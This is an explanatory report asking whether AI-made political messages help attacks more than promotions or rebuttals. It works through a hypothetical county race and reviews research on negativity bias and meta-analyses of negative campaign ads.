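# Does AI Persuasion Favor Attack over Defense in Political Contests?

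## What counts as attack, defense and an advantage

Election campaigns try to change what voters think of the candidates by praising their own candidate, criticizing the opponent, or answering the opponent's criticism. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now help with all three. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write campaign messages and argue with voters in live conversation, and other AI tools produce voices, images and video. Political scientists have studied for decades whether attacks move voters more than positive messages do. AI raises the further question of whether these tools help the attacking side more than the side that has to answer.

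The usual tests of persuasion risk from language models do not show whether the models favor attack over defense. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had seven models argue with survey participants about the minimum wage and about in-state college tuition for immigrants living in the country illegally. This kind of test measures how far a model can move opinion on a policy, but it cannot measure who gains in an election because there is no candidate to praise or criticize. Models could make every kind of campaign message more persuasive to the same degree. If they mainly strengthen attacks, however, every campaign has a reason to go negative.

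*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers a general reason to expect AI to favor attack. It argues that offensive uses of AI are often easier to build than defensive ones, because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. The argument draws on cybersecurity, but politics differs from hacking in an important way, because voters see the attack and some of them think less of the candidate behind it.

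### Six kinds of message

In a hypothetical race for county executive, Dana Whitlock is running against Paul Reyes. Some years ago, when Reyes was on the county board, he voted to move two rural clinics into one new building.

| Message | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A message meant to lower voters' opinion of an opponent | Whitlock's ad: "Paul Reyes voted to shut two rural clinics." |
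| Promotion | A positive message meant to raise voters' opinion of the candidate it supports | Whitlock's ad: "As mayor, Dana Whitlock kept our hospital open." |
| Contrast message | A message that praises one candidate and criticizes the other | Whitlock's ad: "Whitlock kept a hospital open. Reyes shut two clinics." |
| Rebuttal | A reply by the attacked side that denies, explains or answers the attack | Reyes's ad: "Both clinics moved into a bigger building, with the same doctors." |
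| Correction | A statement by a third party, such as a fact-checker, that a claim is false | The local newspaper: "False. The clinics merged and still see patients." |
| Prebunking (also called inoculation) | Warning people of a misleading claim and answering it before they meet it | Reyes's email, a week before the attack: "You may soon hear that I shut two clinics. Here is what the vote did." |

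Whitlock is the sponsor of the attack, meaning the candidate it is made for, and Reyes is the target. The sponsor need not pay for the ad. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), which tracks political advertising on television, found that about 29 percent of the ads candidates aired on their own in the federal races of fall 2024 were purely negative, compared with about 71 percent of interest groups' ads. *How Negative Campaigning Impinges on the Political Game* (Nai and Walter, 2016) links the growing share of attacks from outside groups to the damage an attack can do to its sponsor's credibility.

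An attack need not be false or unfair, and a promotion can mislead. Contrast messages are harder to classify. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Candidates More Negative than Democrats* (2018) labels an ad negative if it features only the opponent, positive if it features only the favored candidate, and contrast if it features both. Benoit (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of Research on the Functional Theory of Political Campaign Discourse*, objects to giving a whole ad one label. His example is a George W. Bush spot from 2000 on prescription drugs, about two-thirds of which attacked Al Gore while the rest promoted Bush. In the fall 2024 counts, roughly 48 percent of ads were negative, 30 percent contrast and 22 percent positive, so counting contrast ads as negative raises the negative share from about 48 percent to about 78 percent.

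### Two things called defense

In discussions of AI and elections, "defense" can mean answering an attack, which covers rebuttals, corrections and prebunking. It can also mean promotion, or making a positive case for a candidate whom the other side is attacking. Benoit distinguishes the two. He calls positive statements "acclaims" and uses "defenses" only for refutations.

Defense can mean promoting a candidate or rebutting an attack, and the two should be measured separately. Comparing attacks with promotions shows which kind of message a campaign should send next, while comparing attacks with rebuttals shows whether an attacked candidate can recover. A language model might write strong promotions and weak rebuttals, or the reverse, and a single score for "defense" would hide that difference.

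There are also reasons to expect rebuttal to be harder than attack. Benoit argues that a candidate who answers an attack looks reactive, has to talk about the opponent's chosen subject, and has to repeat the charge, which may inform voters who had missed it. In his account, attacks have one drawback, which is that many voters dislike mudslinging, and promotion has none. These arguments about campaign strategy don't measure how many points a candidate loses from each drawback.

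### Net effect and what a reply leaves behind

Backlash is the fall in voters' opinion of the sponsor that an attack causes. Meta-analyses of attack ads do find it, so a study that records only the damage to the target will flatter attacks. The remedy is to measure both candidates:

**Net effect = change in the sponsor's rating − change in the target's rating**

Suppose voters rate each candidate from 0 to 100. Whitlock's attack lowers Reyes's rating by 3 points and Whitlock's by 2, so its net effect on Whitlock's margin over Reyes is −2 − (−3) = 1. A promotion that raises Whitlock's rating by 2 and leaves Reyes's unchanged has a net effect of 2 − 0 = 2. The promotion helps Whitlock more against Reyes, even though the attack causes the largest change in a single rating, 3 points.

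The attack advantage is the amount by which attacks outperform promotion or rebuttal on a stated measure. In this example, it is 1 − 2 = −1 on net effect, but 3 − 2 = +1 if we count only the change in the rating each message is meant to move. Because the sign can change with the measure even when the voters and messages are the same, a claim about the attack advantage has to specify the measure.

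Reyes then replies with a rebuttal that restores 2 of the 3 lost points. The attack's residual effect, meaning the part that remains after a rebuttal or correction, is a loss of 1 point for Reyes. If the attack caused no backlash, Whitlock keeps a net gain of 0 − (−1) = 1. If Whitlock lost 2 points to backlash, the net effect is −2 − (−1) = −1, so Whitlock would have done better not to attack.

| Case | Sponsor | Target | Net effect |
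|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Attack with backlash | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Attack without backlash | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Attack with backlash, then rebuttal | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Attack without backlash, then rebuttal | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The arithmetic assumes that the rebuttal doesn't change Whitlock's rating. A convincing rebuttal might lower it further by making the attack look dishonest, so an experiment has to measure both ratings again after the reply. Both ratings also have to come from the same study. In *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) call the same difference "net affect". They point out that findings about targets and findings about attackers often come from different studies, and that comparing the two sets of findings does not directly measure the net effect.

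A positive net effect is enough for an attack to help in a two-candidate race where the one with more votes wins. But Nai and Walter note that under proportional representation, every vote a party loses weakens it in parliament and in the coalition talks afterward, even if its target loses more.

### Three ways AI could favor attack

"AI favors attack" can mean that, message for message, an AI-made attack moves voters more than an AI-made promotion or rebuttal does. One reason to expect this would be negativity bias, the tendency to give negative information more attention or weight than equally strong positive information. Deepfakes (AI-made video, audio or imagery showing a real person saying or doing something they did not) might also favor attack, if a fabricated scandal hurts a candidate more than a fabricated triumph helps one. An AI label, a notice that AI was used to make a message,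 could have the opposite effect if it makes voters think worse of the sponsor.

The claim can also be about the damage that remains after the other side replies. Two attacks may each lower the target's support by 3 points, but after a rebuttal the remaining loss may be 0.5 points for one and 2.5 for the other. An experiment that ends before the rebuttal would show equal effects for both.

The claim can also be about cost, speed and reach, even if there is no difference in what a single message does. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated from simulations that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. It also concluded that chatbots were probably not a substantial threat at that time, because campaigns had no easy way to get large numbers of voters to talk to one. The cost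 estimates are for persuasion in general and don't separate attack from defense. If AI halves the cost of both attacks and rebuttals, neither side gains an advantage. Speed seems more likely to favor attackers, since a sponsor can make up a charge in minutes, while the target has to find the record of an old vote before answering.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), a paper on military theory, measures the attacker's advantage by dividing what the defender spends by the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success. If Reyes spends $300,000 on rebuttals and Whitlock needs at least $100,000 of attacks to keep Reyes 1 point down, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means an easier attack. The paper's main finding is that the ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border achieves little because the attacker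 can go around it, so completing the wall far more than doubles its value. In the paper's models of invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Cheap AI for everyone might therefore shift the balance even if both campaigns use identical tools. It is doubtful that the later shift toward defense would carry over to elections, because an opponent can always think up a new charge that the candidate has not prepared for.

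### Attack advantage and AI uplift

AI uplift is the extra persuasive effect of an AI-made message over a human-made message of the same kind. In the study by Chen and colleagues, conversations with chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. This gives only a rough idea of the size of AI uplift, because the messages also differed in format. The median conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled people in a single medium and also found the AI more persuasive.

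Uplift of this kind says nothing yet about attack. Go back to the clinic race and suppose that human writers produced both messages, the attack with a net effect of 1 and the promotion with a net effect of 2. If AI adds 1 point to each, they become 2 and 3. Both campaigns now persuade more voters, and the attack advantage is still −1. If AI adds 3 points to the attack and only 1 to the promotion, the results are 4 and 3, and the advantage has swung from −1 to +1. In general:

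**Change in attack advantage = AI uplift for attack − AI uplift for promotion**

The same formula works with rebuttal in place of promotion. Equal uplift has to mean equal in points, because an AI that doubled effects of 1 and 2 points would raise them to 2 and 4, widening the gap from 1 point to 2.

A study in which AI-made attacks work better than AI-made promotions has found an attack advantage, but human-made attacks may already have had the same advantage. To learn what AI changed, researchers also need to compare human-made attacks with human-made promotions.

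### How studies measure an effect

Campaigns do not choose their tone at random. The Wesleyan Media Project's *95 percent of pro-Trump ads attack Harris* (2024) reports that in the weeks after Joe Biden left the 2024 presidential race, nearly all broadcast ads for Donald Trump were pure attacks, while almost half of those for Kamala Harris were promotional. The election result cannot show which approach worked better, because the candidates, their budgets and the news about them also differed. Candidates who are behind also tend to attack more, which can make attacks look like a cause of losing.

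A randomized survey experiment gets around this problem. In their first study, Chen and colleagues recruited 12,988 people online. On the immigration question, they randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot, a video of a human advocate or a placebo video unrelated to politics. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the difference in their answers afterward estimates the effect of the message. The design loses some realism because participants had agreed to take part and answered right after the message, before an opponent could reply or they had weeks to forget it.

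Results come in several units. A scale point is one step on a rating scale, such as 0 to 100 or 1 to 5, while a percentage point of vote is one voter in every hundred. The two are easy to confuse. For example, Chen and colleagues report an effect of "0.203 scale points", but they had first reduced a five-step scale to support or no support, so the figure means about 20 more supporters per hundred people. Ratings also do not convert into votes at a fixed rate. Reyes could slip from 80 to 77 among loyal supporters and still keep all their votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, in which AI shifted attitudes and also got people to sign petitions and give money. There was no sign that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behavior.

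To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If ratings of Reyes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a 3-point fall is 0.15 standard deviations.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Lau and colleagues converted each finding to standard deviations and gave more weight to findings from larger samples, so that a small classroom experiment with a large effect could not dominate the estimate. Benoit, Leshner and Chattopadhyay (2007) observe that when the average difference between negative and positive ads is zero, both may have persuaded voters or neither may have, and that finding out which requires a comparison with people who saw no ad.

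## Negativity bias in judgment, attention and sharing

Negativity bias is the best psychological reason to expect attacks to persuade more than promotions. It should make a charge against Reyes sway voters more than equally strong praise of Whitlock. Psychologists have gathered evidence of this bias for decades, though much of it comes from research on topics that have little to do with elections, such as taste, gambling and pain.

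### How bad outweighs good

Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divide negativity bias into four components. One is potency: a bad event has more effect than a good event of equal size. For example, losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. Their political example is that in American presidential elections, the president's party loses votes after economic downturns but gains almost none after upturns.

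Dominance means that a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good. Someone who does both should feel neutral if the two feelings simply add up, but under dominance that person feels worse off. Rozin and Royzman regard dominance as the most robust component of negativity bias. It would mean that a voter who hears one good thing and one equally strong bad thing about Reyes ends up with a low opinion of Reyes, so promotion would be a weak answer to an attack.

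Bad events also gain force faster than good ones as they come closer, although the direct evidence for this steeper gradient is thin. In one experiment, rats' pull away from an electric shock grew more steeply with closeness than their pull toward food. In another, people rated a pair of events, one good and one bad, more negatively when both were due tomorrow than when both were a month away. Similarly, Nai and Walter expect attacks to gain on positive messages as election day approaches, because negative reactions grow faster than positive ones as a campaign intensifies. The last component is differentiation, meaning that people have a richer vocabulary for bad things than for good ones, which may give an attacker more distinct things to write.

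Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, reviewed a wider range of research and found hardly any exceptions to the pattern in their title. For example, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the day after. The findings closest to politics are that bad information about a new acquaintance generally counts for more than good information, and that bad impressions form faster and are harder to undo. These findings fit a little-known challenger better than an incumbent whom voters have judged for years.

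The review by Baumeister and colleagues is better evidence that the bias is widespread than that it is large. They started from about 100 replies to an email to a psychologists' mailing list, and they cared more about agreement across fields than about the quality of the evidence in each. Rozin and Royzman are more cautious, calling the bias "far from universal". People tend to see nearly neutral things as mildly good, and some research on impressions suggests that bad outweighs good only when both are strong. Mild criticism of Reyes might then sway voters no more than mild praise of Whitlock.

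*Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, a British Psychological Society interview with a co-author of the 2001 review about a later book, explains that the rule assumes all else is equal. Campaign messages rarely meet that condition. Researchers can compare gains and losses of money on a common scale, but they have no such scale for keeping a hospital open and closing two clinics. If Whitlock's attack beats Whitlock's promotion in an experiment, the clinic story may have been stronger than the hospital story. Baumeister and colleagues add that many good events can outweigh a single bad one, so a candidate with enough good news might survive an attack even if the bias is real.

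### Why a politician's faults might count for more

Richard Lau, a political scientist and co-author of the 2007 meta-analysis of attack ads, proposed two explanations for negativity bias in judgments of politicians. The first is that people mostly expect good things of others, so a fault stands out by contrast. The second is that people care more about avoiding losses than making gains, so they look harder for signs that a candidate would harm them.

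The two explanations have different implications for a campaign full of attacks. If attacks draw attention by contrast, they need a positive background to stand out, but most ads in the fall 2024 federal races contained an attack. A voter who already expects the worst of politicians may barely notice another attack, so each one could lose force if AI floods a race with them. Under the cost-avoidance explanation, attention depends on what the voter stands to lose, so a patient of one of the clinics has a reason to listen even to the tenth ad about them.

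The finding that voters punished downturns but hardly rewarded gains fits cost avoidance, though it would also fit contrast if voters had come to expect growth. Stuart Soroka, who studies negativity in political news, argues on the Cambridge Blog that paying more attention to bad news is practical because good news is less likely to require people to change what they are doing. Baumeister and colleagues make a similar evolutionary argument that overlooking a danger even once may be fatal, while a missed opportunity may only cause regret.

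### Attention, measured in the body and in clicks

*Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (Soroka, Fournier and Nir, 2019) tested whether people around the world react more strongly to bad news than to good news. The researchers showed BBC News reports to 1,156 people in 17 countries on six continents. Each person watched five international reports, some positive and some negative, and one good and one bad story from their own country. One positive report showed a zoo releasing gorillas into the wild, and a negative one covered a war crimes investigation. The researchers recorded skin conductance, which measures arousal, and heart rate variability, which they used to measure attention.

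Both measures were higher on average during negative reports, but individuals varied widely. Warren (2019), summarizing the study for the British Psychological Society, writes that most people reacted more as a report became more negative, while many showed no change or reacted less. Country explained little of this variation, and political views don't seem to explain it either. Nai and Walter cite research suggesting that the bias is stronger among conservatives, but *Negativity Biases and Political Ideology* (2020), by the team that ran the original study, found no strong support for such a link across the 17 countries. A campaign would therefore have trouble using a voter's country or party to predict their reaction to an attack.

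A later replication in the Netherlands makes the average effect look less certain. Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, showed four of the original clips to volunteers and analyzed the skin conductance of 97 of them. The standardized effect of negativity was 0.019, less than half the original 0.042, and its confidence interval (−0.019 to 0.056) included both zero and the original estimate. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the result as a success, but "inconclusive" seems more accurate. Even in the original data, the effect was statistically significant in only nine of the 17 countries.

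Dubèl and colleagues also asked people how aroused they felt. On a nine-point scale, ratings averaged 6.45 after positive clips and 4.76 after negative ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Reported arousal was almost unrelated to skin conductance, so whether bad news arouses people more than good news depends on how researchers measure arousal. The evidence that negative clips produced negative feelings was much clearer. It came from people's own ratings and, somewhat less firmly, from activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown.

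Clicks are closer to what a campaign would want to measure. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues used the archive of Upworthy, a website known for clickbait. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy ran thousands of randomized trials that showed visitors different headlines for the same story. The researchers fixed their hypotheses before they received the data for the final test. After filtering, they had 12,448 trials with 53,699 headlines, which visitors saw about 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times.

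For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39 percent, so one negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views. The effect was strongest for stories about government and the economy, although such stories drew fewer clicks overall. It also appeared on a site that presented itself as a positive news outlet.

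Words linked to sadness raised clicks, but words linked to fear lowered them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Moral language also lowered clicks and weakened the effect of negative words. An ad that calls an opponent dangerous or corrupt might therefore gain less than the overall estimate for negative words suggests. Upworthy randomized whole headlines, which differed in more than one word, so the estimate for a single word relies on statistical adjustment for things like length and complexity.

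Headlines on a general website are not campaign messages, but *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative* found a similar preference in political news. This laboratory experiment compared the stories participants chose to read with the kind of news they said they wanted. They preferred negative stories regardless of what they said, and those most interested in politics were more likely to choose these stories, which suggests that voters who complain about attacks may still click on them.

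### What people pass on

Fear and anger did less for clicks than earlier research on sharing had suggested, and Robertson and colleagues think this may be because clicking is private and sharing is public. People share only a small part of what they read, partly to show which group they belong to and to protect their reputation. Still, negative articles tend to get both more clicks and more shares. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) found the advantage in sharing when users post links from news sites, and these posts put articles in front of people who never visit the sites.

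*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a review article, concludes that moral and emotional language speeds up sharing, and that anger, disgust and outrage have strong effects within ideological networks. Moral language reduced clicks on Upworthy, however, so the best wording for getting shares may differ from the best wording for getting readers. Sharing within ideological networks also limits what a widely shared attack can achieve. If Whitlock's supporters mostly pass the clinic ad to one another, it reaches many people who had no intention of voting for Reyes.

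### From noticing an attack to changing a vote

The clinic attack wins Whitlock a vote only if a voter notices, remembers and believes it. The voter then has to think less of Reyes without turning against Whitlock as much, and vote differently.

The evidence for negativity bias is strongest for attention, and there is some evidence for memory. Rozin and Royzman describe an experiment in which people named the color of the ink in which words appeared. They took longer when the word was an undesirable trait, which suggests that its meaning distracted them, even when the good and bad traits were equally extreme. Afterward, they also recalled more of the bad traits. Nai and Walter cite the 2007 meta-analysis as evidence that people remember negative campaign messages slightly better. However, a memory test right after reading doesn't show what voters will remember weeks later.

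The studies of news clips and headlines didn't test belief. Viewers had little reason to doubt the BBC, and nobody asked Upworthy's readers whether they believed what they clicked on. Nai and Walter report that American students found negative ads less informative and less useful for forming an opinion than positive ones. They also describe Swiss referendum campaigns in which voters reasoned less thoroughly when the tone was negative, which might lead voters to miss a false charge. Other researchers they cite argue that negative ads contain more facts about candidates' records and that anxious voters look for more information, which would make a false charge easier to catch.

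Research on first impressions gives some reason to expect a lower rating for the target, because bad traits weigh heavily in judgments of strangers. But people may pay more attention to bad information without giving it more weight. *Negativity Bias in Media Multitasking* (2016) distinguishes the extra attention people give to bad things from the extra feeling those things produce, and cites a theory that losses can hold attention even when people value losses and gains equally. A voter could watch the whole clinic ad and still decide that merging two clinics was sensible.

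In most of these experiments, the bad information doesn't come from a rival who stands to gain, so they provide little evidence about backlash. *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (2015) found that people judged those who passed on warnings of danger to be more competent, which is one reason to expect attackers to escape punishment. Whitlock might benefit by presenting the merger as a threat to patients. But if voters consider the attack nasty, it is itself bad information about Whitlock, and negativity bias gives it extra weight. The theory therefore predicts a larger fall for Reyes and a larger backlash against Whitlock, but not which will be greater.

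A strong reaction may also leave people's choices unchanged. *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion* (2025) reports an experiment outside politics in which a negative news video raised viewers' negative feelings from 13.4 to 18.9 points, while a neutral video left them at about 13. The bad mood did not make people more reluctant to take risks, whether or not they knew the odds. Only the finding about economic downturns here concerns actual votes, and voters experience a downturn themselves but hear about Reyes's vote from an opponent.

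The evidence for negativity bias therefore gives much stronger support to an attack advantage in attention and reach than to one in persuasion. As a rough calculation, suppose 100,000 people see an attack headline with one negative word and another 100,000 see a promotional headline with one positive word. At Upworthy's average rate, about 1,422 would click on the attack and 1,376 on the promotion, a difference of about 3 percent. In the earlier example, the attack improved Whitlock's margin by 1 point among those who saw it and the promotion by 2, so the attack would need twice as many readers to have the same total effect. If the attack gained another 3 percent over the promotion each time people shared the messages, it would take about 21 rounds of sharing to reach twice as many readers.

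With AI, this small advantage could lead campaigns to attack habitually. Upworthy commonly had its editors propose 25 headlines for a story, then tested the most promising ones. A language model can write hundreds, and it can write promotions as easily as attacks. But a campaign that keeps whichever version gets the most clicks will tend to select negative wording. Whitlock's campaign could run the attack because it drew 3 percent more readers, even though the promotion would have helped Whitlock more.

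## The 1999 and 2007 meta-analyses of negative campaigning

Negativity bias should make an attack hurt both its target and its sponsor, and only measurement can show which loses more. Lau, Sigelman and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Negative Political Advertisements*, combined 123 findings from 52 studies and concluded that negative ads were no more effective than positive ones. The research then more than doubled, so Lau and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2007 with 294 findings from 111 studies. They had 43 findings about votes, up from 18, and reached the same conclusion.

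### What the researchers counted

The 2007 analysis included only studies of real or invented candidates or parties competing for votes, which ruled out product advertising and news of a politician's wrongdoing outside an election. Each finding had to compare a negative message or campaign with a positive, neutral or less negative one. The team accepted each study's definition of "negative", so the analysis includes some findings about contrast ads as well as findings about pure attacks. They also wrote to about 275 scholars asking for unpublished work, because studies that find no effect often don't get published in journals.

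The claim that negative campaigning "works" implies that attacks are memorable or informative, lower opinion of the target more than opinion of the sponsor, and win votes. Lau and colleagues treated memory and knowledge as intermediate steps and judged the claim mainly by candidate ratings and votes. Because attacks were usually compared with positive messages, the results mostly concern attack versus promotion and provide little evidence about attack versus rebuttal.

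The standardized difference between two groups, written *d*, is simple to calculate for an experiment. Many surveys and election studies instead use regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with campaign tone while holding other factors constant. For these, the team used the formula

***d* = 2*t* / √*df***

where *t* is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and *df* (degrees of freedom) is close to the number of cases. A *t* of 2 gives a *d* of 0.2 with 400 cases but only 0.04 with 10,000. The formula lets real elections into the average, but its output measures how closely tone and outcome go together, which is different from what one ad does to one voter.

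The researchers weighted findings by sample size and adjusted for unreliable measurement, since random error in people's answers makes a standardized effect look smaller than it is. Most studies didn't report how reliable their questions were, so the researchers had to assume a value. The correction makes the estimated effects larger but also more uncertain.

### The results, outcome by outcome

In this table, a positive number favors the attack's sponsor, so a positive number for opinion of the target means that the target's rating fell.

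| Outcome | Findings | Simple average | Weighted by sample size | Also corrected for measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the message | 21 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Opinion of the target | 31 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Opinion of the sponsor | 40 | −0.37 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Sponsor's rating relative to the target's | 10 | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| Intended vote | 27 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
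| Actual vote | 16 | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

People remember attacks somewhat better than positive messages, though results differ sharply between studies. Shortly before the 1997 British election, party activists found negative posters far easier to recall than positive ones (*d* = 2.62). In a 1992 experiment with American students and members of civic groups, positive ads about issues were more memorable (*d* = −1.15).

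The target's rating fell in 22 of 31 findings and the sponsor's in 33 of 40. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the fully corrected average effects are losses of 2.8 points for the target and 4.2 for the sponsor. The estimate for the target is only just statistically significant, and the estimate for the sponsor is firmer. The evidence that attacks hurt their sponsors is therefore at least as strong as the evidence that they hurt their targets.

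Only 12 of the 43 findings about votes favored the attacker. Five of those were more than trivial in size, and five findings of similar size went against the attacker. The unweighted average for actual votes shows a modest loss for attackers, but weighting reduces that loss to almost zero.

On average, negative campaigning had close to zero effect on turnout and slightly lowered trust in government (−0.07). *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation* (Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg, 2022) also found that incivility lowers trust (−0.19).

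Weighting by sample size is somewhat suspect because it favors large surveys, which did not randomly assign people to see an attack. It cuts the estimated damage to the target from 0.29 to 0.11, because the largest effects come from small experiments and the smallest from big surveys. In a 1994 experiment with 451 prospective jurors, the target's rating fell by 1.40 standard deviations. In two analyses of Senate election surveys with 6,110 respondents, the damage was between 0.03 and 0.07.

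### How the target can fall without the sponsor gaining

The simplest explanation is that backlash against the sponsor cancels the damage to the target. In the experiment with prospective jurors, the sponsor's rating fell by 1.52, slightly more than the target's. But in a 1992 experiment with 116 undergraduates, the sponsor's rating fell by 1.18 and the target's by 1.90, so the sponsor gained 0.72 relative to the target.

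Only ten findings compare the two candidates directly, and they are a weak basis for any conclusion. One of them, a 1993 study in which 201 undergraduates rated ten real ads, has an enormous effect of −4.38. Removing it changes the simple average from −0.28 to about +0.18 and raises the average weighted by sample size to roughly zero. Nearly three-quarters of the participants come from one set of presidential election surveys, for which Lau and colleagues report slightly lower liking of the candidates overall. It is unclear whether this measures how much one candidate gained on the other. Lau and colleagues say the evidence on net ratings is inconclusive, which seems right. The case against an attack advantage depends more on the 43 findings about votes.

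The sponsor's column may also reflect more than backlash. Suppose a promotion raises Whitlock's rating by 2 points, while the clinic attack leaves it unchanged. A study that compares the two ads will show Whitlock 2 points lower after the attack. That difference matters to a campaign choosing between the ads, but it isn't backlash, because the attack didn't lower Whitlock's rating.

To isolate backlash, researchers need ratings from before the attack or from people who saw no ad. A few of the 111 studies have such ratings, and their results conflict. During the 1993 Canadian election, 110 students rated the candidates before and after a series of controversial attack ads. The attacker's rating fell by 0.32, and the target's rose by 0.35. In an experiment during the 1988 US presidential race, likely voters who saw an attack from the candidate they liked less rated that candidate 0.75 higher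 than a group who saw no ad. Some attacks therefore cause backlash, but others don't, and the average of −0.21 probably overstates it.

### What other meta-analyses add

Allen and Burrell published a meta-analysis of negative political advertising in 2002. *A Meta-Analysis of Political Advertising* (Benoit, Leshner and Chattopadhyay, 2007) reports Allen and Burrell's results as correlations of 0.058 for damage to the target, −0.15 for opinion of the sponsor and 0.036 for intended vote. If the groups are of equal size, these convert to about 0.12, −0.30 and 0.07 standard deviations. As in the 2007 table, the sponsor was harmed more than the target, and votes hardly moved. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the two teams summarized much of the same research.

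Benoit and colleagues tested whether political ads have any effect. They included only studies with a control group or with measurements before and after the ad, and they excluded regressions unless they could also get simple correlations. They found correlations of 0.17 with attitudes toward candidates and 0.19 with vote choice, although the vote figure comes from just three studies with 1,067 people. These correlations are much larger than the differences between attacks and promotions. Both kinds of ad can probably persuade, with neither reliably more persuasive than the other. However, the hypothesis was only that ads influence vote choice, and the analysis pooled ads of every tone, so it can't show that attacks move votes toward their sponsors.

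No later meta-analysis seems to have replaced the one from 2007. Nai's *Why We Need to Pay Attention (Again) to Negative Campaigning* still treats it as the authoritative estimate of electoral effects. The Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* concludes that later work has generally confirmed it.

### Objections to the near-zero average

Many of the experiments used fictional candidates, whom participants knew only from the ads. This could hide an attack advantage if real campaigns worked differently. Lau and colleagues compared studies of real and fictional candidates and found smaller effects on both the target and the sponsor when the candidates were real, though the difference appeared only in the unadjusted figures. Artificial settings thus seem to exaggerate both effects.

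Research on corruption supports this suspicion. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) found that learning of a politician's corruption reduced their vote share by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments but had no effect on average in field experiments. Incerti attributes part of the gap to weak treatments in the field, so the true effect may lie in between. Experiments with invented candidates may also be a fair guide to contests where voters know almost nothing about either candidate, which is common in local races.

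Critics also object that seeing one ad in a laboratory is different from living through a campaign. The 2007 analysis includes studies of entire campaigns, and the number of ads people saw had no consistent effect on candidate ratings or votes. In individual studies that varied the number of ads, repetition sometimes hurt the attacker. In a 1994 experiment, participants rated the sponsor of one negative ad 0.28 lower than the sponsor of one positive ad, and the gap was 0.74 with two ads of each kind. In a 2003 experiment with attack ads from an Illinois Senate race, seeing more ads improved opinion of the attacker at first, but people who saw three liked the attacker less than people who saw one or two.

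Jasperson and Fan, in *An aggregate examination of the backlash effect in political advertising*, studied repeated exposure to ads in a real campaign rather than isolated ads. They tracked daily opinion of the challenger, Rudy Boschwitz, over the last six months of the 1996 Senate race in Minnesota. Paul Wellstone's attacks lowered Boschwitz's standing by more than Boschwitz's positive ads raised it. Boschwitz's own attacks hurt him more than they hurt Wellstone.

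A harder objection to answer is that the average combines fair criticism with abuse. Lau and colleagues do not list civility among their general moderators (factors that might make an effect larger or smaller). Yet the meta-analysis includes an experiment by Brooks and Geer in which 1,748 participants rated civil attacks only a little less fair and informative than positive ads (−0.14) and uncivil attacks much less so (−0.51). A researcher interviewed by Reasons to be Cheerful reports that incivility lowers approval of the attacking politician more than approval of the target.

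Relevance may matter in a similar way. Shapiro and Rieger played radio ads to college students, who considered attacks on issues relatively fair and attacks on a candidate's image relatively unfair. The issue attacks left the sponsor ahead of the target, while the image attacks caused a backlash. This suggests Whitlock could gain by criticizing the clinic vote and lose by mocking Reyes. But a campaign can't tell from an ad's text alone whether voters will find it fair. *Incivility Does Not Exist* points to growing evidence that the effects of aggressive rhetoric depend on how voters perceive it, and voters may perceive the same ad differently.

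Trailing candidates attack more, which complicates studies of real elections. A study of 191 Senate elections from 1992 to 2002 found that incumbents did significantly worse when they campaigned negatively (−0.64), while challengers did somewhat better, though not reliably so (0.26). Attacks may suit challengers better, or incumbents may attack only when they are in trouble. Across the whole literature, Lau and colleagues found no sign that attacks work better for challengers.

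Random assignment removes this bias, and the experiments show no average gain for attackers either. In one field experiment during the 2004 presidential election, an organization in Minnesota gave young undecided voters either a positive or a negative message. The positive message won more votes for John Kerry, but only by a trivial 0.02. Later field studies have had more mixed results. In *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari found that an attack in an Italian mayoral race helped a third candidate rather than the attacker or the target.

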